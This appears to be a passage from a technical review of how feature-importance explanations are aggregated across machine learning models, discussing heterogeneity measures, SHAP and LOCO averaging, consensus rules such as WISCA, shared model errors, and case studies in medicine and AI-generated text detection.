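where K is the number of studies and Q is the weighted sum of their squared deviations from the mean. Noise alone would give a Q of about 118. The reported I² of 69.4% implies a Q of about 386, so many of the differences are real. But I² doesn't show whether the directions differ. For the length of a run it was 91.4%, although shorter runs were more successful in 111 of the 119 combinations.

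Importance scores usually have no sign, so a feature that raises the predicted risk in one hospital and lowers it in another can score high in both models. The average will then look like strong agreement.

A real difference in importance can also arise when the feature's effect is the same in both datasets. In a linear model, permutation importance is proportional to the feature's variance. If age has the same coefficient in two hospitals but half the standard deviation in one, its importance there is a quarter as large.

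Something similar may have happened in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of childhood anaemia in 16 countries. It averaged SHAP importance over the countries, and the child's age came first in all four models. Age stood out most in Guatemala, Rwanda and Liberia. In Armenia and Bolivia, importance was spread more evenly across features, which the study links to smaller and more homogeneous samples. Agreement among the four models makes the average more certain, but it doesn't show how much importance varies between countries.

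Random-effects formulas can also combine models of a single dataset. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) uses them to pool a variable's importance over nearly optimal models and calculate a prediction interval. The interval is for the variable's importance in another good model of the same data, not in a different population.

### Vocabulary richness in AI-generated text

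In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish AI-generated from human text whatever the source. They used human texts from ten domains, including news, reviews, stories and scientific writing. Thirty language models from seven families, including LLaMA and GLM, received the first 30 words of a text and wrote a continuation.

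El Attar and colleagues described each text by 284 features in 11 groups, such as parts of speech, emotion and readability. The vocabulary-richness group has only three features: the number of distinct words divided by the total, the share of content words, and a count of rare words. Every classifier was a linear support vector machine, so differences between them came from the data.

They measured each group's importance by LOCO, removing all of its features at once, with macro F1 as the performance measure. For one category, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to the category that belong there) and recall (the share of the category's texts that the classifier finds). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and AI text.

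They ran this test in three main arrangements:

- A pooled classifier learned from all generators and domains, and they tested it on new texts from the same sources.
- Seven separate classifiers each learned from one generator family and faced new texts from that family.
- Seven further classifiers each learned from six families and faced texts from the seventh.

In the pooled classifier, removing the three vocabulary-richness features lowered macro F1 by 14.3 points, from 0.832 to 0.689. Removing any other group lowered it by at most 1.5 points. The results for the separate families were very different. For each family's own classifier, the table shows the change in macro F1, in points, when the vocabulary-richness features are removed, and the group whose removal lowered macro F1 most.

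| Generator family | Own classifier | Family held out of training | Most important group in own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | +1.6 | −7.3 | Parts of speech |
| OpenAI | +0.3 | −12.1 | Psycholinguistic features |
| LLaMA | −0.8 | −18.0 | Parts of speech |
| EleutherAI | −2.4 | −2.9 | Vocabulary richness |
| OPT | −3.2 | −13.6 | Vocabulary richness |
| BigScience | −5.7 | −5.7 | Vocabulary richness |
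| FLAN-T5 | −9.5 | −14.4 | Vocabulary richness |

The families' own classifiers lose 2.8 points on average, and none loses as much as the pooled classifier, which loses 14.3. The pooled figure therefore doesn't describe any of the seven families. This is probably because a family's own classifier can use quirks of that family in place of vocabulary richness, while the pooled classifier has to use one set of weights that works for all of them.

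### Testing importance by transfer

A top-1 vote among the seven separate classifiers would give vocabulary richness four votes, parts of speech two and psycholinguistic features one. By that count, vocabulary richness seems to matter for only four of the seven families. When El Attar and colleagues held each family out of training, however, removing vocabulary richness hurt performance in all seven cases, and more than removing any other feature group.

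GLM is an example of why the two results differ. A classifier trained on GLM's texts does slightly better without the vocabulary richness features, so GLM would count against them in a vote. But a classifier trained on the other six families loses 7.3 points on GLM's texts when these features are removed. The features carry information about GLM that a classifier doesn't need if it has already learned from GLM's texts.

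The vote shows which features are hard to replace when data from the target group are available. For a detector that will face new generators, the transfer test is the relevant test because it shows which features still help without such data.

A transfer test can also show that a unanimous vote is misleading. Suppose one generator uses far more commas than people do and another uses far fewer. Comma frequency could rank first in both generators' classifiers, but a classifier trained on one generator would misclassify text from the other.

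Seven families are still a small sample. If we treat the changes in the table as exact and independent, the prediction interval is about −13 to +7 points for an eighth family's own classifier, and −25 to +4 if that family is held out. The second interval is only a rough guide, because the held-out classifiers share most of their training data, but it extends above zero, so an eighth family might not show a loss when held out, even though all seven did.

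The same pattern held across text domains. Removing the vocabulary richness features lowered macro F1 in all ten held-out domains, by 2.0 to 27.8 points. Removing other feature groups raised the score in some domains and lowered it in others. Removing surface features such as text length, for example, raised it by 3.8 points on one set of stories and lowered it by 2.6 on one set of news texts.

El Attar and colleagues also tested the pooled classifier on four new domains, with AI texts from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. It reached a macro F1 of 81.1% with all 284 features and 89.4% with only the three vocabulary-richness features. On texts from the original sources, the full set did better, with 83.2% compared with 78.0% for the three features. Many of the other 281 features were therefore useful only for data like the training data. The transfer result is an average, and with all features, macro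 F1 was about 98–99% on CNN news articles but below 50% on dialogue summaries.

Part of the measured importance may come from the classifier's cutoff between human and AI text. On held-out families, the mean AUC was 0.957 and the mean macro F1 was 0.624, so the classifiers ranked the texts well but often put the cutoff in the wrong place. Vocabulary richness may help partly by keeping the cutoff in the right place.

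The rare-word count raises another doubt. It counts words that occur nowhere else in the same part of the dataset, so its value depends on the other texts there and could change in practical use. El Attar and colleagues removed the three features together, so their result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from this count.

### Leaving out one text generator at a time

Shan and colleagues studied a similar problem with 14 features, eight generators and five domains. They trained logistic regressions under 14 conditions: one on all the data, one for each domain and one for each generator. The features' permutation importance rankings often differed. The median rank correlation between two conditions was 0.43, with a range of −0.55 to 0.86.

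The rankings looked much more stable when Shan and colleagues pooled the data and left out one generator at a time. The mean rank correlation was 0.92, and the mean Jaccard similarity of the top-five lists was 0.84. Two lists that share four of their five features have a similarity of 0.67, so the mean would be about 0.84 if half the pairs had identical lists and the rest differed by one feature. When they left out one domain at a time, the mean correlation was 0.83 and the mean similarity was 0.80.

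As in the brain-age study, much of this stability comes from overlapping training sets, since any two sets share six of their seven generators. The figures are also not strictly comparable with the median of 0.43, because these rankings used the size of the coefficients. Leaving out one generator is a useful check on whether a single generator determines the pooled ranking, but it does not show that the ranking fits each generator.

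The consensus ranking did not fit GPT-OSS-120B, whose own ranking had a mean correlation of −0.075 with the other 13. Lexical diversity, the share of distinct words in a text, was the most important feature in the pooled data. Scrambling it lowered accuracy by 41 points for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, but by almost nothing for GPT-OSS-120B.

Shan and colleagues also tested each of these classifiers only on the remaining generators, so this was not a transfer test. The closest they came was training new classifiers for two further generators, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Lexical diversity ranked first and fourth in these classifiers. Entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its word use, had been in the top five for all eight original generators but was in the top five for neither new one.

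### Agreement between methods in three languages

*Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (Kakouros and Myllylä, 2026) ranked 88 acoustic features separately for Finnish, French and Slovak, using five methods that included random forest importance, SHAP and permutation importance. To get a consensus top five for each language, it kept the features that at least two methods rated as important and ordered them by average and best rank.

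The rule reduces the influence of any one method, but it can't remove differences between the languages. Each language had a different top feature, and only one feature, a measure of high pitch, was in all three top fives. When Kakouros and Myllylä pooled the languages, the top five included a feature that was in none of the separate lists. One possible reason is that autistic children produced 84% of the Finnish utterances but only 56–57% of the others. In the pooled data, a feature that merely identifies the Finnish recordings can therefore help predict autism.

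A classifier trained on Finnish and Slovak transferred poorly to French. It was right for only 28% of the French utterances, while always answering "autistic" would have been right for 57%. But the French data came from nine children and the Finnish data from 12, so differences between individual speakers or recording conditions could look like differences between languages. Repeating the ranking with one child left out at a time would help to separate the two. If leaving out one child changed the French top five as much as it differs from the Finnish top five, there would be little evidence that the languages need separate rankings.

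## Is it better to average the explanations or to explain the averaged model?

The consensus rules so far combine scores, ranks or votes from separate models. An analyst can instead average the models first and explain the averaged model as a single predictor. Its output for each case is the mean of its members' outputs. The two approaches give the same numbers for some importance measures but can rank features differently for others.

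### When the two approaches agree

Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, proved that the SHAP values of an averaged model are the averages of its members' SHAP values:

φⱼ(averaged model) = (1/M) Σₘ φⱼ(model m)

Averaging the SHAP values of several models gives the same result as computing SHAP values for the averaged model. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of differences between average outputs, and the weights are the same for every model. In the averaged model, each of these outputs is the mean of the members' outputs. If age contributes 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 to one patient's predicted risk in three models, it contributes 0.25 in the averaged model. In tests on ensembles of 10 to 100 neural networks, the two calculations agreed to five decimal places.

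The same holds for integrated gradients, an attribution method for neural networks and other smooth models. It moves in a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the case x and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The derivative of a mean of several functions is the mean of their derivatives, and the same is true of integrals. Attributions from methods that rely on these operations therefore average in the same way as the models' outputs. Laberge and colleagues call such methods linear in the model.

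The models must share a background sample or baseline, and the analyst must average their outputs on the scale that the attributions use. Suppose two models give a patient probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90. The mean probability is 0.70, but the mean of the log-odds (0 and 2.20) is 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The average of the log-odds SHAP values therefore explains a prediction of 0.75, even if the hospital uses 0.70.

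### When attributions have opposite signs

An importance score for a whole dataset usually drops the signs of the attributions, and then the two approaches can differ. In this example, two models each give one case the following SHAP values:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Size in the averaged model | Average of the two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

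B ranks first in the averaged model, but A ranks first by average size. The value of 0 for A is right for an auditor if the averaged model makes the decisions. The value of 2 describes how strongly a typical member relies on A, which matters if a company will deploy one of the two models. The averages of absolute scores discussed earlier also describe a typical member's reliance on a feature.

The absolute value of a mean is never larger than the mean of the absolute values. A feature's mean absolute SHAP value in the averaged model is therefore at most the average of the feature's scores in the member models, and the two are equal only if no two members give the feature SHAP values of opposite sign for the same case.

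If the goal is to learn what predicts the outcome in the world, the better choice depends on why the signs differ. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that a feature with no real effect can get a nonzero Shapley value by chance, especially in a small dataset, and that these chance values could cancel out over several model fits. Suppose a useless feature's attributions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their absolute values average about 0.80 however many models the analyst trains, while the mean of 25 independent attributions has an average absolute value of 0.16. However, models trained on the same data share some chance errors, which don't cancel.

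Neural networks can have very different attributions even when their predictions match. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can put every case in the same category and still have completely different gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each feature) almost everywhere. Their proof starts with any bounded, piecewise smooth function and shifts it by a constant in each region so that it gives the required category there. The shift doesn't change the gradient within the region.

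They also retrained networks on seven datasets and compared gradient-based attributions. On a small German credit dataset, two networks with different random seeds shared on average only 27% of their top five features (1.35 features) for the same applicant. The same network's explanations for different applicants shared 20%. Some features had attributions with opposite signs in different networks. On census data the networks agreed much more, with a mean rank correlation of 0.83.

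Averaging the networks' attributions doubled, on average across the datasets, agreement on key measures. This is evidence that the averaged attributions are repeatable, but they could still be wrong.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, consider the cancellation of opposite signs an advantage because it penalises disagreement between models. They averaged signed attributions from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network, after scaling each model's attribution vector for each case to length 1. If one model predicted the other category, they reversed its signs before averaging so that all three explanations referred to the same category.

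This average doesn't explain any averaged model, partly because the scaling is not linear. Suppose one model has attributions of 0.03 and 0.04 for two features, and another has 3 and −4. After scaling, these become 0.6 and 0.8 for the first model and 0.6 and −0.8 for the second. The second feature averages exactly 0, although its effect was 100 times larger in one model than in the other. Another reason is that Vascotto and colleagues used a different attribution method for each type of model.

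Averaging different attribution methods doesn't always help, even when they all explain the same model. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) applied ten methods to image classifiers, hid the 20 patches of each image that an explanation ranked highest, and measured the classifier's performance afterwards. A lower score meant a better explanation. On one large image collection, the simple average scored 0.37, worse than the best single method's 0.34.

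### The case for averaging predictions

LOCO is a difference between two errors, and errors are not linear in the model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that explaining the averaged model is more accurate for such measures.

Their argument starts from the best possible model, the one with the lowest expected error in the whole population. The excess risk of a trained model is how much higher its expected error is. Its error on a test set differs from the best possible error for two reasons:

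measured error − best possible error = excess risk + sampling error

The sampling error arises because the test set is finite, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Applied to LOCO's two models, the full model f and the retrained model f₋ⱼ, this gives

measured LOCO − true LOCO = excess risk of f₋ⱼ − excess risk of f + sampling error

Suppose the best possible error is 1.00 with a feature and 1.50 without it, so the feature's true importance is 0.50. The trained models have errors of 1.40 with the feature and 1.70 without it, so the measured importance is 0.30. The measured importance is 0.20 too low because the full model's excess risk is 0.40 and the reduced model's is 0.20.

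Averaging the LOCO scores of ten such pairs of models would still give about 0.30. Averaging reduces random variation among the scores but doesn't change the average excess risk. Some of the sampling error also remains if all the pairs use the same test cases.

Averaging the predictions can reduce the excess risk itself. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10, but their average prediction of 11 has a squared error of 1. If the loss function is convex, as squared error is, then by Jensen's inequality the averaged model's excess risk is never higher than the average of its members' excess risks. With squared error, it is lower whenever the members' predictions differ.

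Earlier theory often treated the excess risk as negligible. Paillard and colleagues point out that this requires a model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), while the error of a large neural network with d features may shrink more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)). With 20 features, ten times as much data would reduce the error by 44% at the first rate but only 10% at the second.

### How large the gain should be

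Jensen's inequality alone does not guarantee a better LOCO score, because the score depends on the difference between two excess risks. If one falls much more than the other, the difference can grow. Paillard and colleagues therefore derive a more specific result for squared error:

error of LOCO from the averaged model = (average error of the members' LOCO scores) × (r + (1 − r)/B) + sampling error

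B is the number of models and r is the correlation between their outputs. The factor comes from the usual formula for the variance of an average. With B = 10 and r = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. In the example above, the excess risks would fall from 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.22 and 0.11. The measured importance would rise from 0.30 to 0.39, and its error would shrink from 0.20 to 0.11.

Adding models helps only up to a point, because the factor can't fall below r. With r = 0.9, averaging ten models reduces the error by only 9%. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two features are perfectly collinear and two models each rely on a different one. The models give identical predictions, so r is 1 and averaging them doesn't improve accuracy, although their explanations have nothing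 in common.

The formula also depends on a questionable step in the proof. The excess risk of a model under squared error is the sum of its squared bias (the error that remains in the average over many retrainings) and its variance. Averaging predictions reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged. The proof takes the squared biases of the full and the reduced model to cancel, which requires them to be equal. (Its last line also has 1 in place of r, apparently a misprint, since the line before it has r.)

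If the squared biases differ, the difference remains in the LOCO score however many models the analyst averages. Suppose half of each excess risk in the example is squared bias. Averaging then reduces the excess risks only to 0.31 and 0.155, so the error of the importance score is 0.155 instead of 0.11.

The averaged model can even give a less accurate LOCO score than averaging its members' scores does. Suppose the full model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, and the reduced model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Both excess risks are 0.40, so they cancel, and the members' scores are correct on average. If averaging the predictions multiplies each variance by 0.55, the excess risks become 0.265 and 0.355, and the measured importance is 0.09 too high. The case for averaging predictions therefore depends partly on experiments.

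### Tests on synthetic and biological data

Paillard and colleagues used three standard test functions whose relevant features are known. One of them, Friedman 1, is

y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄ + noise

They fixed the number of features at 20, so 15 of the features in Friedman 1 are useless. In the main comparison, they trained neural networks on bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement from the data), with 512 cases and 100 random seeds. They treated estimates from 100,000 cases as the true importance of each feature.

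On all three functions, LOCO scores from the averaged model had a lower mean squared error than averaged LOCO scores and better separated relevant features from useless ones. On Friedman 1, averaging the scores sometimes reduced their variance more, but the remaining bias made the total error larger. The averaged model also did better with SAGE, a Shapley-based measure of how much each feature reduces a model's error.

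The advantage was smaller when the members were trained on the same sample with different random seeds. In that setting, it was larger for neural networks than for random forests. With TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, the averaged model gave more accurate scores, but both approaches separated the relevant features from the rest almost perfectly.

Paillard and colleagues tested both approaches on breast cancer data covering 50 genes in 572 patients. Ten of the genes were known from earlier research to help distinguish tumour subtypes, and the team scrambled the other 40. Computing LOCO scores for an average of ten models placed more of the known genes near the top than averaging the models' separate LOCO scores did, for both neural networks and logistic regression.

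The largest dataset came from the UK Biobank, a long-term health study. Paillard and colleagues predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people from 50 blood proteins, selected from 2,922 because they had the strongest individual linear associations with it. They trained ten boosted-tree models with different settings on bootstrap samples. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for single models.

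Both approaches identified leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, and other well-known markers of obesity. They differed on two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors and have known links to fat mass. Explaining the averaged model gave these proteins clearer importance, while the error bars of their averaged scores largely overlapped with zero. This result is biologically plausible, but it can't be checked against a known true ranking. The learning rates of the ten models ranged from 0.01 to 1, so some of the models may have been poor. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each model might have narrowed the difference between the two approaches.

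### Why permutation importance gains little

Averaging predictions brought almost no benefit for permutation importance, even though the averaged models predicted much better. The same was true of conditional feature importance, which replaces a feature's values with new ones drawn to fit the case's other features. Both measures compare the same model's errors before and after the feature's values are changed, so the model's excess risk appears in both errors and largely cancels. LOCO compares two different models, whose excess risks can differ.

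The two approaches can give different permutation scores. In a linear model, a feature's permutation importance depends on its squared weight. For a feature with a variance of 1, the average of the models' scores therefore exceeds the averaged model's score by twice the variance of the feature's weight across the models. The difference is small if all the models have similar weights, but it can be large when features are near-copies of each other.

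In the earlier example, where each model picks one of three copies, every copy had a higher average score than the unrelated feature (0.67 against 0.32). The averaged model spreads its weight evenly over the copies, so each copy scores 0.22 and the unrelated feature ranks first. The theory of Paillard and colleagues excludes this case for permutation importance, because it assumes that every combination of feature values can occur in the data.

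### Averaging the parameters

Models with the same structure can also be combined by averaging their parameters, such as neural network weights. For linear models this is equivalent to averaging the predictions, but for neural networks it usually isn't, and it can make the predictions worse.

In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) tested parameter averaging with small networks that learn a weight, or mask, for each feature. A second network makes the prediction from the masked features. They trained the system ten times with different seeds, averaged the parameters of the ten mask networks, and ranked the features by the average mask that the combined network produced.

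In the main synthetic dataset, one feature determined the outcome in 45% of cases, another in 35% and a third in 20%, while the other seven were irrelevant. The single mask networks often ranked the three relevant features differently, but the averaged network ranked them correctly in all ten repetitions of the whole procedure. TabNet, a neural network with built-in importance scores, did so in only four.

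However, the averaged network's importance values were further from the intended weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 than those of single networks, mainly because it gave more weight to useless features. Averaging also worked less well for mask networks with five hidden layers, although limiting the size of their parameters helped. Parameter averaging may therefore stabilise a ranking from shallow networks, but it is a poor way to estimate how much each feature matters.

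### What the averaged model hides

An averaged model has one feature ranking, even if its members disagree. Laberge and colleagues used five neural networks, trained on 1,000 cases and four features, to illustrate the problem. The first two features, x₁ and x₂, had exactly symmetrical roles in the data, so they should have been equally important in any case where their values were equal. The averaged model was more accurate than any member, with a typical error of 0.42 compared with 0.47 to 0.62. Yet for one such case, its SHAP values were 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂.

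Four of the five networks ranked x₂ above x₁. The fifth ranked x₁ above x₂ and was the second most accurate, but the averaged model's explanation shows neither its ranking nor its accuracy.

Shaikhina and colleagues suggest reporting the variance of each SHAP value across the models in an ensemble, along with its mean. In their tests on census data, this variance was more than five times as high for cases where the models' predictions disagreed unusually strongly. The variance estimates changed little once an ensemble had about 60 models.

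In the example with five networks, the standard deviations are 0.68 for x₂ and 0.58 for x₁, nearly as large as the difference of 0.75 between the two features' means. This is a reason to doubt the order of x₁ and x₂, but separate standard deviations don't show how many networks ranked them in that order. All five networks ranked both features above the other two, so that result is much more secure than the order of x₁ and x₂.

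## Does agreement among models mean that the feature matters?

A consensus ranking puts a feature near the top when many models or explanation methods rate it highly. Researchers use artificial data to test whether such agreement identifies the right features. They write the formula for the outcome themselves, so they know which features should come first.

### The WISCA experiments

*WISCA* compares six consensus rules on six artificial datasets with 10 to 75 features. In each dataset, three or four features determine the outcome and the rest are noise. The researchers trained six types of model on every dataset, from a linear model to a neural network, and explained each model with several methods. These included permutation importance, SHAP and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to slightly altered versions of the case.

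They merged the explanations of each model separately, so this test uses the same rules to combine explanation methods rather than models.

Five of the rules were the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, the mean rank and a top-5 vote. The sixth, also called WISCA, is the researchers' own. It averages min-max scaled attributions but gives more weight to cases that the model predicts confidently. For a case with a predicted probability of p, the weight is

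1 − 4p(1 − p)

A prediction of 0.50 gets no weight, a prediction of 0.75 gets a weight of 0.25, and a prediction of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.96. For numerical outcomes, the weight falls as the prediction error grows.

The researchers scored each merged ranking by its hit rate:

hit rate = (Σᵢ hᵢ / i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

Here n is the number of true features, and hᵢ is 1 if the feature in position i is true and 0 if it is noise. A perfect ranking scores 1. If there are four true features and the score counts the top five positions, a noise feature in fourth place lowers the score only to 0.98, while one in first place lowers it to 0.62.

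WISCA ranked all the true features first for every model on datasets 1 to 4. The vote did so on datasets 1, 2 and 5 but did worse on 3, 4 and 6, where the nearest-neighbour models predicted poorly. No rule was perfect on dataset 6, but WISCA did slightly better than the vote. The arithmetic mean also did well, though usually not quite as well as WISCA. The geometric and harmonic means did very badly, as expected with many zero and negative attributions.

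The mean rank succeeded in only a few cases, partly because the software ordered tied features arbitrarily. Permutation importance often gives many features a score of exactly zero. If 56 of 60 features score zero, a true feature among them can be ranked anywhere from 5th to 60th.

### What the hit rate leaves out

WISCA was perfect on datasets 1 to 4, but these came from the 2023 study in which the same researchers developed an earlier version of their rule. On the two new datasets, the vote did better on one and WISCA did slightly better on the other. *WISCA* notes that the vote had an advantage too, because the researchers chose its cutoff of five knowing how many true features there were.

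The hit rate also ignores how much each true feature matters. In dataset 6, the outcome category depends on the sum

X = 13·F27 − F22 + F16² − 1.5·F12

All features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F27 accounts for 97.5% of the variance of X. F12 accounts for 1.3%, and the other two for about 0.6% each. A ranking with the three weak features on top, a noise feature fourth and F27 fifth would still score 0.98.

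The formulas also limit X to values between −2.5 and 14, so three of the six intended categories never occur. In dataset 5, one of the three categories never occurs and another contains about 95% of the cases.

The features are independent, so none is a near-copy of another. The datasets also have no missing variables or faulty measurements. A high hit rate therefore shows only that a rule can separate signal from random noise, which is the easiest part of the problem.

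### The 2023 forerunner

The earlier study, *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, tested six rules with five types of model. Its own rule also multiplied every attribution by (2 × AUC − 1)², a weight for the model's accuracy.

The paper's main example in favour of this weight is a nearest-neighbour model on dataset 4 with a score of 0.517. The arithmetic mean of the model's explanations missed some of the four true features, while the new rule found them all. The model was mediocre, since the paper's results table gives 0.517 as R², the share of variance explained. The paper also mislabels the figure as an AUC, which would make the model barely better than guessing, although the outcome was numerical.

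The accuracy weight can't explain the improvement either, because it multiplied all of this one model's scores by the same number, which left their order unchanged. The rescaling of the attributions is a more likely cause.

In the 2023 study, the arithmetic mean was the best of the existing rules, and the researchers considered the vote unreliable. In the later study, the vote did slightly better than the mean on datasets 1 and 2. The ranking of the rules therefore depends on details of the setup, even when the data stay the same.

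### Combining models and methods on 45 datasets

Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2021), in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, merged importance scores from several models and several methods. They generated 45 datasets with 20, 60 or 100 features, and between 20% and 100% of the features affected the outcome. They trained a random forest, boosted trees, a support vector machine and a neural network on each dataset. They then computed permutation importance and SHAP for every model, plus integrated gradients for the neural network, which gave nine sets of scores.

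Their majority vote, which is different from a top-k vote, finds each feature's most common rank and averages only the scores that produced that rank. If three sets of scores rank a feature first and one ranks it second, the method drops the fourth score.

The table shows the mean absolute error of the merged scores, multiplied by 100. The SHAP column already combines the four models, so the comparison shows what the other methods add.

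| Share of features that matter | SHAP only | Mean of all nine sets | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 80% | 14.2 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

Averaged over all the datasets, the vote had a 14% lower error than SHAP, the best single method. But when only 20% of the features mattered, the vote's error was 41% higher than SHAP's. Its overall average is therefore a poor reason to choose the vote when an analyst expects few of the features to matter. The simple mean never had a higher error than SHAP, though when 20% to 60% of the features mattered, the difference was smaller than the standard deviations.

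Rengasamy and colleagues also concluded that noise hardly affected the results, but they added very little of it. By default, the Python function that generated the data draws the features' weights from the range 0 to 100, so even with only four relevant features, their highest noise level would typically account for about 0.1% of the outcome's variance.

They acknowledge that merging can make the best method's scores worse by mixing them with poorer ones. When all the methods disagree, they recommend investigating why instead of relying on the merged result.

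### A committee of 85 bird classifiers

Real data rarely come with a known answer, but in photographs, an outline drawn by people around the object can partly substitute for one. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) used 85 neural networks that identify bird species. For each photo, they calculated which areas each network relied on, rescaled the results and averaged them. They then checked whether the areas with the highest scores lay inside the bird's outline.

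The average explanation matched the outlines better than any single network's explanation did. Averaging over random groups of about 15 networks worked nearly as well as averaging over all 85. Networks whose explanations were closer to the consensus tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 when the explanations came from LIME.

This is good evidence that averaging removes scattered errors. But an outline shows where the bird is, not which parts identify its species. A network that correctly relies on the beak alone would match the outline badly, while an average over networks that use the beak, wings and tail would match it well.

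The photos were also favourable, since each showed one main object. Li and colleagues give an example with several objects, where the consensus did not always match the outlines. Their networks had all learned from the same large image collection and then from the same bird photos, so they could easily have shared some errors.

### The effective number of models

A simple model shows why common errors matter. Suppose the importance score of feature j in model m is

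Iⱼₘ = θⱼ + bⱼ + eⱼₘ

where θⱼ is the true importance, bⱼ is an error that all the models share, and eⱼₘ is an error specific to model m. Averaging over many models shrinks the specific errors but leaves bⱼ unchanged.

Let r be the correlation between the errors of two models, which here equals the shared part of the error variance. By the same variance formula as for averaged predictions, averaging m such models reduces the error variance only as much as averaging this many independent models would:

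effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) r)

With m = 10 and r = 0.7, the effective number is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. It stays below 1/r, or about 1.43, however many models the analyst adds.

An analyst can't detect the problem from the spread of the scores, because bⱼ is the same in every model. If a single model's error has a variance of 1, the scores of the ten models will have a standard deviation of about 0.55. An analyst who treats the models as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.17 for their average. The actual standard deviation of the average's error is 0.85, five times as large.

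Models trained on the same dataset can share errors caused by chance patterns in it. Training each model on a separate part of the data makes these errors more independent, but Xu and colleagues found that this made no meaningful difference to merged explanations of image classifiers. This may be because chance patterns were not the main source of error. Splitting a dataset cannot remove biases from its collection or labelling, because every part contains them.

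Models can also agree because their algorithms are similar. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan compared the ten most important words for individual restaurant reviews. Two linear support vector machines that differed only in their penalty had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.76. One of them had a similarity of 0.38 with boosted trees and only 0.18 with BERT, a pretrained language model. BERT was the most accurate model, so the close agreement between the two linear models was not a sign that they had found the best words. A vote that included both linear models would count nearly the same list of words twice.

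Part of the difference from BERT arises because Lai and colleagues scored features by their coefficients in the linear models and by attention weights in BERT.

### Three tree ensembles and breast cancer

In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, Bamodu, Nezam and Chung (2026) trained eight models to distinguish malignant from benign breast lumps. Their data contained 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 samples. They compared the SHAP rankings of a random forest and two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and LightGBM.

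All three had the same top three features, which were the perimeter, area and number of concave points of the most abnormal nuclei. The study takes this as evidence of "algorithmically invariant signals" rather than artefacts of a particular model.

The evidence covers only three tree ensembles, two of which use boosting. The reported rank correlations were 0.86 between the two boosting models, XGBoost and LightGBM, 0.82 between XGBoost and the random forest, and 0.67 between LightGBM and the random forest. If the models' errors were as strongly correlated as their rankings, whose average correlation is 0.78, the effective number of models would be 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78), or about 1.2. The real number may be higher, because rankings also correlate when models correctly detect the same signal, and rank correlations alone cannot distinguish shared signal from shared error.

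Comparing the tree ensembles with different algorithms would have been more informative, and Bamodu and colleagues had already trained some. Their logistic regression was the most accurate model, classifying 112 of 114 test cases correctly compared with 109 or 110 for the three ensembles, but they left it out of the consensus. It might have ranked the features differently, because the perimeter and area of a roughly round nucleus carry almost the same information, and the regression's ridge penalty tends to divide the weight between them.

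Even with all eight models included, the evidence would have depended on the same data. All the samples came from one American institution, so a fault in its imaging could have affected every model.

The conclusion may well still be right, because pathologists already regard enlarged, irregular nuclei as a sign of cancer. This knowledge doesn't depend on the dataset, so it supports the result more strongly than agreement from a third tree ensemble does.

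### When an important variable is missing

Every model can rely on the wrong feature if the right one was never recorded. Suppose an outcome depends only on x₁, with a weight of 1, but the dataset contains x₂ instead. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight of 0.8, and every other accurate model must rely on x₂ too. If someone adds x₁ to the data, the best weight for x₂ drops to zero.

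x₂ helps to predict the outcome from the available columns, but the models' agreement on its importance is misleading if the analyst wants to know what would matter once the missing variable is available.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, found this pattern in the credit data that Rudin and colleagues used. When the share of a person's credit accounts with a balance was the only feature, it seemed clearly important in all near-optimal models. As more features were added, the range of its importance came to include zero. The external risk estimate remained important in every near-optimal model after all the features were added.

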